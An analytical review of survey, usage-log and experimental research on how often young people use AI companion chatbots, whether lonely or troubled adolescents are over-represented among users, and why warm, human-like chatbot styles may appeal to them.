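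### Differences between groups

The evidence on gender is mixed. Robb and Mann found that boys were slightly more likely than girls never to have used an AI companion (31% against 25%). McClain and colleagues found that boys and girls used chatbots at similar rates and for mostly the same tasks. OnSide, which asked about using AI for a broad mix of purposes, found that 41% of boys and 36% of girls in England had done so.

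Bickham and colleagues found a much larger gap in the United States. Among young Americans who had used chatbots, 39% of boys and 24% of girls frequently socialised with them. Boys were also more likely to role-play social situations (40% versus 23%). Almost all the statistically significant gender differences in the survey were among Americans. Common Sense Media lists boys among the teenagers most vulnerable to dependence on technology, but the evidence that boys use chatbots for company more than girls do comes mainly from this one survey.

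Pew found clearer differences by ethnicity. Among Black teenagers, 21% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. But the share who used chatbots for fun didn't differ detectably among the three groups. The people who use chatbots for support may therefore be quite different from those who use them for fun, and a survey that combines the two uses would partly hide that difference.

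Companion use varies between countries roughly in line with general chatbot use. In Bickham and colleagues' survey, 34% of Brazilian teenagers frequently socialised with chatbots, compared with about 30% of American and 14% of French teenagers. Daily use for any purpose followed the same order, at 46%, 36% and 20%. This is consistent with the ordinary-use view, which implies that teenagers who have a chatbot open all day also end up chatting with it, but three countries are too few to establish a pattern. The New Zealand online safety organisation Netsafe (2026) reported slower uptake of AI companions in its youth survey.

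AI companion use isn't concentrated among young adults. Elon University's pollsters classed 36% of internet users aged 18 to 29 as companion users, and 38% of those aged 30 to 49. Their definition included using a chatbot for amusement, which 66% of companion users did.

### What people type

Companies' usage data show much lower figures for companionship than surveys do. The data record what people do with chatbots, so they don't depend on memory or on how a teenager reads a question. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play made up 0.4%, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reported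 that the researchers called the 1.9% "fairly small".

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used an automated tool to sort about 4.5 million Claude conversations. In 2.9% of them, people sought emotional or psychological support, such as relationship advice, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%.

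But these are shares of messages or conversations, while the surveys measure shares of people. If every ChatGPT user sent 50 messages a week, including one about a friendship, only 2% of messages would be about friendships. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is nearly 48 million messages a day. Anthropic didn't analyse individual users, so its 0.5% could come from many people who occasionally want company or from a few who want it constantly.

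The analyses also leave out the young people the surveys cover. Claude is only for adults, and OpenAI excluded users under 18, as Gizmodo noted when it compared the results with Common Sense Media's figures for teenagers. The analyses measure adults' messages, while Common Sense Media's figures measure whether teenagers have ever used a companion, so both could be right.

These records also don't cover apps built for companionship. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play and warns that patterns may be very different on companion platforms. It also excluded conversations about writing stories and fictional dialogue, which may have removed some of the fantasy role-play popular on Character.AI.

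*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined how people describe characters on Character.AI and found that most of the popular ones were explicitly intimate or hinted at intimacy. Only 5% of the popular characters had descriptions of non-intimate relationships, and one of these, an awkward but happy family, had drawn more than 35 million interactions. The descriptions don't show what users typed or how old they were, but a platform like this clearly has a very different mix of uses from ChatGPT or Claude.

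More recent figures suggest that personal use is growing, but they don't show how much of it is companionship. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work-related share of consumer ChatGPT messages fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025. Most personal use is for things other than companionship, such as planning a holiday. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined people's chat histories and found that participants used ChatGPT as a companion less often than in other roles, but that this use gradually increased. Many of the companion conversations concerned mental health.

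In 2026 Anthropic analysed another million conversations. About 6% sought personal advice, and 12% of those were about relationships, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. That makes relationship advice about 0.7% of all conversations. The 6% includes questions about careers and personal finance, so it shouldn't be read as a doubling of the earlier 2.9%.

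OpenAI now updates its usage data regularly, and *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026. One of its categories, "expressing", covers messages in which users share views or feelings without wanting information or action. This is a poor measure of companionship because it leaves out personal messages that also ask for advice. If a boy tells ChatGPT that he misses his ex-girlfriend, the message counts as expressing, but if he adds "what should I do?", it belongs in another category.

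Conversation records also differ by country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers a fairly young group of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Between 55% and 64% of their conversations were personal. Self-reflection was especially common in Brazil, where Bickham and colleagues found the most socialising with chatbots.

### What high prevalence leaves open

The surveys support the ordinary-use view's explanation of why most teenagers try chatbots, but they don't show that lonely and sociable teenagers are equally likely to use them.

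High prevalence limits how much more likely isolated teenagers can be than others to use companions. In the hypothetical town, 15% of teenagers are isolated. If 72% of all teenagers there use companions, then at least 67% of those who aren't isolated must use one, even if every isolated teenager does. Isolated teenagers could therefore be at most about 1.5 times as likely as the others to be users. This limit doesn't apply to emotional support, because if only 12% of teenagers use chatbots for that, all of them could be isolated.

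The ordinary-use view is strongest when "companion use" means having tried a chatbot for almost any sociable or amusing purpose, because such use is so common that loneliness can't make an enormous difference to who does it. Under a narrower definition, only a minority of young people use companions, and loneliness could matter much more.

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 89% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who used AI had used it for fun. Among these users, 45% of those who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Among all the children surveyed, 14% of those who were often lonely said they would talk to a chatbot first about such things, compared with 3% of those who were hardly ever or never lonely.

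## Whether lonely young people are over-represented among users

Other surveys mostly find gaps in the same direction, but smaller than the nearly fivefold difference Common Sense Media found in who would turn to a chatbot first. Lonely young people are over-represented among those who use chatbots for company or comfort, but only slightly among those who use them for any purpose. It is less clear whether isolated young people are over-represented, because most surveys ask how young people feel about their relationships rather than how many they have.

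### Company and schoolwork

The Danish survey by Herbener and Damholdt shows that it matters what people use chatbots for. Students at 15 high schools answered questions about their loneliness, social support and chatbot use. According to Dolan, the 39 students (2.4% of the sample) whose "friend-like" conversations were social or supportive were significantly lonelier and felt less supported than students who didn't use chatbots. They were also lonelier and felt less supported than students who used chatbots for practical purposes.

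Dolan doesn't give the size of the difference, but it can't have been tiny. With only 39 students in one group, a simple comparison with the 1,365 who reported no friend-like conversations would reach statistical significance only if the gap were at least about a third of a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance between one student's score and the average). Psychologists would usually call that a small to medium difference. The true gap could be smaller than the measured one, because a difference found with a small group is more likely to reach significance if chance has exaggerated it.

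Of the 234 students who reported friend-like conversations (14.6% of the sample), the other 195 had used the chatbot for things like schoolwork. If those 195 were no lonelier than non-users, counting all 234 as users would shrink the loneliness gap to a sixth of its size, and a researcher could easily miss it.

The students who chatted socially tended to do so when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or wanted to confide in someone. A sense of friendship with the chatbot didn't significantly predict these chats. Herbener concluded that students mainly used chatbots to cope with negative feelings and didn't see them as friends. This fits the compensation hypothesis, but suggests that these students needed relief from bad moods as much as they needed friends.

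*Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in a survey of 1,379 students in China, aged 18 to 31 with an average age of 22. The students rated how often they used chatbots for companionship, and separately for learning, from 1 (never) to 7 (several times a day), and answered a six-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Loneliness correlated at 0.19 with using chatbots for companionship and at 0.09 with using them for learning. Symptoms of depression correlated at 0.17 with companionship use and had no detectable relation to learning use (0.02).

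A correlation of 0.19 is weak. Loneliness accounts for less than 4% of the variation in how often students used chatbots for company. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 56% of the lonelier half of the students would be in the half who used chatbots for company most, compared with 44% of the less lonely half, a relative risk of about 1.3.

Students' companion use correlated much more strongly with their use of chatbots for learning (0.41) than with their loneliness (0.19). This supports the ordinary-use view. But heavier chatbot use in general explains little of why lonelier students used companions more, since holding learning use constant only lowers the correlation between loneliness and companion use to 0.17.

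### Friendly chat and confiding

In a Czech school survey of 42,772 pupils aged 13 to 17, Vorac and colleagues measured self-esteem rather than loneliness, with 18 questions about how pupils saw themselves at home, at school and among their peers. They then used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar answers, and found a high self-esteem group of 13,396 pupils, a moderate group of 16,679 and a low group of 12,697.

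The table shows the share of each group that agreed with a statement or reported doing something. The odds ratios compare the low group with the high group, and the last column gives the low group's percentage divided by the high group's.

| Statement or behaviour | High | Moderate | Low | Odds ratio | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has talked to AI as a friend | 25% | 30% | 43% | 2.24 | 1.7 |
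| AI can replace friends | 11% | 14% | 23% | 2.44 | 2.1 |
| Easier to confide in AI than in a real person | 7% | 11% | 20% | 3.31 | 2.9 |
| AI helps when I feel lonely or sad | 6% | 9% | 17% | 3.08 | 2.8 |
| Told AI something I was ashamed to tell others | 8% | 11% | 20% | 2.96 | 2.5 |
| Talked to AI about sexuality | 5% | 7% | 11% | 2.30 | 2.2 |
| Talked to AI about relationships and feelings | 11% | 14% | 22% | 2.29 | 2.0 |
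| I feel relaxed and safe with AI | 13% | 15% | 24% | 2.17 | 1.8 |
| Writing with AI is easier than with people | 19% | 23% | 32% | 1.95 | 1.7 |
| I can tell AI anything | 16% | 21% | 27% | 1.94 | 1.7 |
| Practised talking to a romantic partner | 16% | 19% | 25% | 1.73 | 1.6 |
| I like talking to AI; it responds the way I prefer | 10% | 10% | 15% | 1.73 | 1.5 |
| Prefer asking AI about relationships or sex | 27% | 31% | 39% | 1.73 | 1.4 |

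Pupils with low self-esteem scored higher than those with high self-esteem on every measure. They were 2.5 to 2.9 times as likely to confide in AI or get comfort from it, but only 1.4 to 1.6 times as likely to enjoy its replies, rehearse a romantic conversation or prefer asking it about relationships and sex.

Only 10% of the high group liked talking to AI for the way it responds, about as few as had told it something shameful, yet the gap for liking it was much smaller. The larger gap in confiding therefore isn't simply because confiding is rarer. Compensation seems to explain who confides in chatbots better than who enjoys them.

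The wording of the question about whether AI helps when boys feel lonely or sad exaggerates the gap between happy and unhappy boys. Boys who rarely feel that way have few chances to find out whether it helps, so some gap would exist even if both groups were equally willing to turn to a chatbot. This objection applies less to the questions about confiding and shame, which show gaps about as large.

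Self-esteem is also an imperfect proxy for loneliness. The high and low groups differed more in self-esteem at home (median scores of 3.83 and 2.50 out of 4) than in self-esteem among peers (2.83 and 2.33). A girl who has plenty of friends but fights constantly with her parents could be in the low group. Vorac and colleagues cite another survey in which adolescents with little family support used AI more intensively and trusted it more than their parents or peers, so trouble at home may matter apart from loneliness.

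The method didn't separate the three groups cleanly. It scored 0.51 on a scale where 1 would mean that every pupil clearly belonged to one group. Pupils placed in the wrong group probably make the differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

A British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, published by the online safety charity Internet Matters as *Me, Myself and AI* (2025), found a similar pattern using a different measure, vulnerability. It classed children as vulnerable if they had special educational needs or a physical or mental health condition that required professional help. Many such children aren't lonely, but on average they may find friendships harder.

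In the survey, 71% of vulnerable children used chatbots, compared with 64% of all children, a ratio of only 1.1. Among users, 50% of the vulnerable children said it was like talking to a friend, compared with 35% overall (a ratio of 1.4), and 23% said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, compared with 12% overall (1.9). These ratios slightly understate the gaps between vulnerable children and others, because the overall figures include the vulnerable children.

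### Lonely users who have friends

One of the few surveys that cover both loneliness and friendships suggests that most companion users have friends. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. The companion users reported more loneliness, though Gault doesn't say how much more.

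Across the 16 countries, a median of 93% of the young people had a close friend they saw in person. Even if all of the other 7% or so used an AI companion, they would make up only 7 of every 33 users, or 21%. At least 79% of companion users must therefore have had such a friend.

Friendless young people could still be over-represented among users. If all of them used AI companions, 28% of other young people would also have to be users to bring the total to 33%, so the friendless could be up to 3.6 times as likely as the others to be users. They could also be no more likely. The survey's published headline figures only set a maximum on how many companion users are friendless.

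Having one close friend is also an easy standard to meet. Gault describes the 93% as having "at least one strong in-person friendship". But Век's *Исследование* (2026), an article in a Russian online newspaper, reports that only 41% of young people rated an in-person friendship as highly supportive and close. A boy whose only close friend has lost interest in him would be among the 93%, and he might well be lonely.

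Young people with friends they knew only online were more likely to use AI for companionship. Having such friends usually isn't a sign of isolation. Although 37% of young people had a close online-only friend, Век reports that only 4% had close digital relationships without also having a friend they saw in person. A teenager who has school friends, talks to a gaming friend in another country and chats with a character on Character.AI may do more of her socialising on a screen.

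The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the study, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). The study found that good friendships in person went with higher wellbeing, and that scrolling through short videos was the only online activity linked to lower ratings of one's own life. Both findings suit Pinterest's marketing. In *The wellbeing edit* (2026), a press release about its teenage users, Pinterest says it offers "a reason to go offline" and contrasts itself with social media that traps people in endless browsing. This overlap doesn't show that Pinterest influenced the research, and the company has less obvious reason to care whether users of AI companions are lonely.

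A bigger concern is that Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries. People who join online survey panels may spend more time online than their peers, so the 33% could be too high.

Other research also provides more evidence about loneliness than about isolation. The Danish survey measured how supported students felt, which partly reflects perception. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* found that 90% of the surveyed students, who all used Replika, were lonely, compared with 53% in earlier studies of US students. But the Replika users also reported high social support. A study reported by PhillyVoice asked chatbot users how many friends and relatives they could confide in, but it didn't include non-users, so it can't show whether people with small networks are over-represented.

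### The surveys side by side

The table below adds the survey by Bonnesen and colleagues in four Ontario school boards. The University of Ottawa reports that students who used chatbots for emotional support were also more likely to feel isolated and to doubt that they mattered to others, but the calculation here is based on emotional problems. Unless otherwise noted, the last column compares the lonelier or more troubled group with the rest.

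| Source | Sample | What counted as use | Measure | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Matters | 1,000 UK children, 9–17 | Any chatbot use | Vulnerability | 71% v 64% of all children; ratio 1.1 |
| Lai and colleagues | 1,379 Chinese students, 18–31 | Frequency of use for learning | Loneliness | Correlation 0.09; relative risk about 1.1 |
| Lai and colleagues | Same | Frequency of use for companionship | Loneliness | Correlation 0.19; relative risk about 1.3 |
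| Common Sense Media | US children who used AI, 9–17 | Had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | Loneliness | 45% v 31%; relative risk 1.5 |
| Vorac and colleagues | 42,772 Czech pupils, 13–17 | Had talked to AI as a friend | Self-esteem | 43% v 25% (low v high); relative risk 1.7 |
| University of Ottawa | 39,761 Ontario students, grades 4–12 | Had sought help with feelings or relationships | Serious emotional problems | 35% v 14%; relative risk 2.5 |
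| Vorac and colleagues | Czech pupils, as above | AI helps when lonely or sad | Self-esteem | 17% v 6% (low v high); relative risk 2.8 |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children, 9–17 | Would talk to a chatbot first about personal problems | Loneliness | 14% v 3% (often v hardly ever or never lonely); relative risk 4.7 |
| Dolan, on the Danish survey | 1,599 high-school students | Social or supportive chats in the past month | Loneliness and perceived support | Users lonelier, probably by at least a third of a standard deviation |
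| Gault, on the Gallup survey | 15,925 people in 16 countries, 15–22 | Had used AI as a companion | Loneliness | Users lonelier; no figure given |

The gap is generally larger for seeking comfort or confiding than for use of any kind. Comparing rows from different surveys is risky, because an Ontario student with serious emotional problems is probably worse off than a Chinese student in the lonelier half of a sample. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable because the measure of loneliness or self-esteem stays the same. The Czech, Chinese, British and American surveys each show a larger gap for the more emotional use.

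Part of the increase is arithmetic, because the ratio between two groups can be larger when a behaviour is rarer. The jump from 1.5 to 4.7 in the American survey is also partly due to a change in the groups being compared. The first figure compares children who were lonely at least some of the time with the rest, while the second compares only the often lonely with the hardly ever lonely, and more extreme groups usually differ more.

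The Chinese results don't depend on either of these effects, because they are correlations across all the students. Among them, loneliness was linked about twice as strongly to using AI for companionship as to using it for learning, although both links were weak.

So far, loneliness has continued to predict companion use as chatbots have spread. Mesch's early internet study suggested that a shortage of friends might distinguish only a technology's first users. But the Danish researchers found that users were lonelier at a time when social chats were rare, and Gallup found the same in 2026, when a third of its respondents had used AI as a companion. The gap may have shrunk, but the two surveys can't be compared directly because they differ in countries, ages and definitions. Researchers would have to repeat one survey with the same questions to measure any change.

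### Self-selection, age and distress

Lonely people may look over-represented because of who answers surveys. If students who like chatbots are keener to take part, as Herbener warned, the survey will overestimate how many students use them. But this will make users look lonelier than non-users only if lonely chatbot users are especially likely to answer. A survey advertised as being about chatbots and loneliness might have this problem, because lonely Replika users are more likely than sociable ones to think it applies to them.

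Lai and colleagues recruited students through online advertisements, so self-selection could have skewed their results. The Czech survey is less vulnerable to this because pupils completed it during school hours under a teacher's supervision. It found gaps at least as large as the one in the Chinese study, so self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. However, pupils may not want to admit to confiding in AI with a teacher nearby. If those with low self-esteem were more embarrassed about it, the true gap would be larger than the survey found.

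Age explains little in the Chinese data, where it had almost no correlation with companion use (0.02). It is harder to rule out as an explanation in the school surveys. The Czech survey's odds ratios essentially match those calculated from the raw percentages, so they don't account for age or gender. Earlier studies give conflicting evidence on how age would affect them. Vorac and colleagues cite one in which 53% of adolescents aged about 17 used generative AI, compared with 15% of those aged about 14, and another in which younger adolescents were more likely to use Snapchat's My AI.

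The Ontario comparison covers a much wider age range, from about nine to eighteen. If older students are both more distressed and more likely to ask a chatbot about relationships, age could explain some of the gap of 2.5. Age is unlikely to explain the whole gap unless both differences are very large.

General distress is a more serious rival explanation. People may turn to chatbots because they are anxious or depressed, and may just happen to be lonely as well. In the Chinese survey, loneliness and depression were correlated at 0.66. When Lai and colleagues included both in one model, loneliness still predicted companion use, but its standardised coefficient was 0.13, compared with a raw correlation of 0.19. The overlap with depression therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the link between loneliness and companion use.

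Even this remaining link seems to exist only among men. Men with more symptoms of depression were lonelier, and lonelier men used chatbots more for company. Among women, depression was more strongly linked to companion use than it was among men, but loneliness did not help predict use once depression was accounted for. A lonely young woman's chatbot use might therefore have more to do with depression than with a lack of company. The researchers speculated that men may see a chatbot as a low-risk way to ease loneliness without admitting that they need company, but no other survey in the table tests this.

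The Czech and Ontario surveys can't separate loneliness from distress. Czech pupils with low self-esteem had a median score of 6 out of 12 on a short questionnaire about anxiety and depression, compared with 3 for those with high self-esteem, and Bonnesen's main comparison is about emotional problems rather than loneliness. These surveys show that troubled young people are over-represented among users, but they are weaker evidence that loneliness in particular distinguishes users.

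A general attachment to phones could also be involved. Gallup combined time spent on a favourite platform, use in bed at night and feeling lost without a phone into one measure of digital attachment. Of those who scored very high, 42% reported pronounced loneliness, compared with 20% of those who scored low, according to Век. If such people also use AI companions more, some of the loneliness among companion users may be common to heavy phone users generally. In the Chinese data, using chatbots for learning made little difference, but such use is a poor measure of attachment to phones.

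None of these surveys found that lonely and other young people were equally likely to use chatbots for comfort. The result for Chinese women comes closest, but only after accounting for depression. Several differences in practical use are close to zero. For example, the correlation between depression and using chatbots for learning is 0.02. Published studies may still make the pattern look more consistent than it is, because a survey that found no difference between lonely and sociable teenagers might seem too uninteresting to publish.

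### How many users are lonely

In the Czech survey, pupils with low self-esteem made up 30% of the sample, about 40% of those who had talked to AI as a friend, and nearly half of those who said AI helped when they felt lonely or sad. A slight majority of this last group still had moderate or high self-esteem.

The same calculation for loneliness requires an assumption about how many young people are lonely. Suppose that 20% are, which is within WHO's range for ages 13 to 29, and that the Czech gaps for self-esteem also hold for loneliness. Lonely young people would then be about 30% of those who talk to AI as a friend (relative risk 1.7) and about 41% of those who find it helps when they feel lonely or sad (relative risk 2.8). If the relative risk were 4.7, as in the American question about whom children would talk to first, they would be 54%. Lonely young people would therefore be a majority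 only for the most dependent kinds of use, unless loneliness is much more common than WHO estimates.

Most lonely young people also don't seem to rely on chatbots. If 17% of the Danish students were lonely, the bottom of WHO's range, that would be about 272 students. Even if all 39 students who chatted socially with chatbots were lonely, at least 86% of the lonely students had not done so in the past month. That survey is old for this subject, but in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 86% of the children who were often lonely did not say they would turn to a chatbot first.

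## Why a warm chatbot may appeal more to a lonely adolescent

Loneliness is a better predictor of whether people confide in chatbots than of whether they use them, perhaps partly because of how chatbots write. Many write like a caring friend, and people with little company may be more likely than others to respond as if a friend had written the message. Responding this way is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human.

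Kim and colleagues draw on a 2007 theory of anthropomorphism by Epley and colleagues. Suppose a boy has nobody to sit with at lunch. His unmet need for company makes him more inclined to see a mind in anything that responds to him, so he feels that Replika understands him. He comes to trust it and feel close to it, then turns to it whenever he is upset, and eventually finds it hard to manage without it. A classmate with plenty of friends might read the same messages and think only that the app is well made.

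The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

### Whether lonely people anthropomorphise more

In *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), published before chatbots like Replika existed, Epley and colleagues found that chronically lonely people, and people made to feel lonely for the study, were more inclined to humanise gadgets and animals or to believe in God. Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci replicated the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism with 178 people in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*. They also found that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship weakened the tendency to anthropomorphise.

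But a larger replication by Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), which surveyed 885 Americans, found little or no sign that lonelier people anthropomorphised more. The measures may partly explain this result. *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750*, the team's letter to the journal, notes that many answers were at the bottom of the scale. Few adults think an alarm clock has intentions, however lonely they are, and a chatbot that writes "I care" is much easier to anthropomorphise.

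Having few social contacts may not have the same effect as feeling lonely. In *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, a study that included 217 adults, lonelier people reported more anthropomorphism in the present, but people with more social ties scored higher on anthropomorphism overall. In *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, Hedrih (2023) described three Chinese studies in which people who felt more connected to others were more likely to see robots as human.

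The most direct test with a real companion chatbot is the 21-day trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), which compared Replika with word games. Guingrich and Graziano measured loneliness before participants knew which task they would get, and also asked how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". Among the 78 people who completed the Replika task, loneliness had almost no correlation with how human they later found the chatbot (0.03), but wanting company had a correlation of 0.40. Wanting company had no detectable relation to how much people humanised the word games, so it doesn't seem to make people humanise everything.

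Guingrich and Graziano point out that chronic loneliness can make people distrust others and lose interest in contact. A boy who has given up on his classmates may not take to Replika either, while a girl who is rarely lonely may take to it quickly on a night when she badly wants company. The sample of 78 people was too small to rule out a weak link with loneliness (a true correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with the result), and the participants' average age was 34.

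### The experiment with two transcripts

Kim and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's style makes it seem more human and easier to trust. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored the student's ideas for a school project. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5 and kept them to nearly the same length (175 and 179 words). Both chatbots encouraged the student to raise the problem with the group.

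The relational chatbot told the student, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The transparent chatbot was polite and sympathetic, but said in its first reply, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting."

The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 |
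| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The adolescents probably thought the warm chatbot was more helpful as well as nicer. Kim and colleagues concluded that the adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, because the difference wasn't statistically significant in their model (p = 0.08). But the gap in helpfulness (0.41) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which was significant, and a simple comparison of the two helpfulness averages would also have been significant.

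Each adolescent rated both chatbots, so differences between adolescents can't explain the gaps in the ratings. The style of the conversation made the relational chatbot seem more human and more trustworthy. But the experiment doesn't show that seeming human produced the trust, since the relational chatbot was also more enthusiastic and more flattering ("That's super brave of you!"). The transparent chatbot told adolescents it had no feelings and also stiffly referred to itself as "it", and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two, although a chatbot could admit to being a machine and still sound cheerful.

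### Who preferred the warm version

Kim and colleagues asked the adolescents which chatbot they would rather use, and 66.8% chose the relational one, 13.8% chose the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents were more cautious when choosing for their children, but 53.4% also chose the relational one. These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither. Including the 31 adolescents who gave those answers, about 60% of adolescents preferred the relational chatbot.

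Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one (average scores of 46.6 and 51.9), higher anxiety (51.3 and 44.9) and more stress (55.8 and 51.6). These scales have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in a reference population, so the gaps are roughly half a standard deviation. Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot also had worse friendships, but the difference was significant only in comparison with those who liked both chatbots. The results for family, friends and anxiety remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the adolescents used AI and for diagnoses such as depression and autism.

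These adolescents' anxiety was close to the average of 50, though, so they weren't an unusually troubled group. Those who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm, but there were only about 35 of them, so a few children could have changed their average noticeably.

The result for social isolation is weaker still. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot scored 16.8 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 14.0 for those who preferred the transparent one and 14.6 for those who liked both. The article gives conflicting results for the overall difference, a borderline one in the text (F = 3.04, p = 0.050) and a clearer one in the figure caption (F = 3.58, p = 0.029). Either way, no difference between any two groups remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

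The isolation scale covers feeling left out and lacking companionship, much like the UCLA Loneliness Scale, so it is closer to a measure of loneliness than of how many friends someone has. The isolation finding is therefore the best match for the claim about lonely adolescents, but it is also the least secure finding in the study. Differences between boys and girls don't fit the claim well, because girls felt more isolated but boys rated the relational chatbot as more human, more trustworthy and closer.

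The adolescents also only read someone else's supposed conversations with a chatbot. A boy who likes the line about always being there when he first reads it might find it hollow after several evenings, or he might grow fonder of the chatbot as it learns about him. Parents rated the adolescents' family and peer relationships, and they may not know much about their children's friendships. Because 58% of the adolescents had used a companion app before, warm chatbots may already have affected some of these relationships.

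### Easier than people, but not more comforting

*Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, October 2026) suggests that loneliness may affect a chatbot's appeal differently at different ages. Greenwood and Shang surveyed 361 Americans who had used chatbots, 179 aged 18 to 24 and 182 aged 48 to 54. Lonelier people were slightly more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans, for example because they could be more open with a chatbot (a correlation of 0.11 after accounting for age group).

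When Greenwood and Shang looked at the age groups separately, loneliness predicted this sense of ease among the younger adults but not among the older ones. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.081), so it could be due to chance rather than evidence that the appeal is specific to youth.

Loneliness did not predict how often people used chatbots or how comforting they found them. This fits poorly with the proposed mechanism, in which lonely people should feel closer to a chatbot and get more comfort from it. A lonely student may find it easier to tell ChatGPT about a bad week than her flatmate, but feel no better afterwards.

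### From closeness to reliance

Seeing a companion as human predicts dependence on it much better than loneliness does. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 666 adult users in China, about four in five of them under 36. The survey measured dependence with questions on topics such as failing to cut down and putting the companion before real people. Dependence correlated at 0.56 with seeing the companion as human and at 0.19 with loneliness. Loneliness had almost no relation to dependence once the analysis accounted for how human the companion seemed and how well it met users' psychological needs.

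This would be expected if loneliness led to dependence by making companions seem more human and more satisfying, but loneliness was only weakly related to seeing the companion as human (0.19), so this route can't account for much. The 0.56 is probably also too high, because the questionnaires overlap. One dependence question asks whether the companion "really understands me as a person", which is close to asking whether it seems human.

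Reddit posts give a better idea of how comfort can turn into reliance. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers, and paraphrased them to protect the writers. One writer could say things to a chatbot because no real person was there to judge. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. But one gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack after waking to find the chatbot site down.

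One teenager knew that a chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing somebody at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot. Anthropomorphism can therefore affect behaviour even when the user understands what a chatbot is. If researchers asked this teenager in a survey whether chatbots have feelings, they might record a "no" and miss the guilt.

In an earlier study, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) read 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They found loneliness or isolation as a reason for using the chatbots in 24 posts (7.6%), compared with 39 for coping with stress or other difficulties, 10 for creativity and 8 for boredom.

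This doesn't mean that 7.6% of teenage users are lonely, or that loneliness is a more common motive than boredom. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", which casual users of Character.AI have little reason to use. At least 224 of the 318 posts gave none of the reasons that the researchers counted. The larger study also selected posts partly for signs of attachment and distress, and its software looked specifically for quotations about loneliness and dependence. Neither study can show how common these experiences are, or whether sociable teenagers have them less often.

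### Loneliness, attachment anxiety and social anxiety

A warm chatbot might also appeal to people because of anxieties that often accompany loneliness but can occur without it. Attachment anxiety is the worry that the people one is close to don't really care or will leave. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* describes social anxiety as discomfort and avoidance that come from fearing other people's judgement. A girl with a boyfriend and several close friends may want a chatbot because it will reassure her for the tenth time in one evening. A boy who dreads saying something stupid may like taking his time over a message that nobody else will see.

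The evidence is at least as good for attachment anxiety as for loneliness. Bartz and colleagues found that attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism more strongly than loneliness did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*. In Greenwood and Shang's survey, it also correlated slightly more strongly with finding chatbots easier than people (0.15, against 0.11 for loneliness), and there was no sign that the correlation depended on age. But Greenwood and Shang tested the two traits in separate models, so some of the apparent effect of each may be due to the other.

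PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a study in which attachment anxiety strongly predicted problematic AI use among people who readily see AI as human, but had no significant relation to it among those with little tendency to do so.

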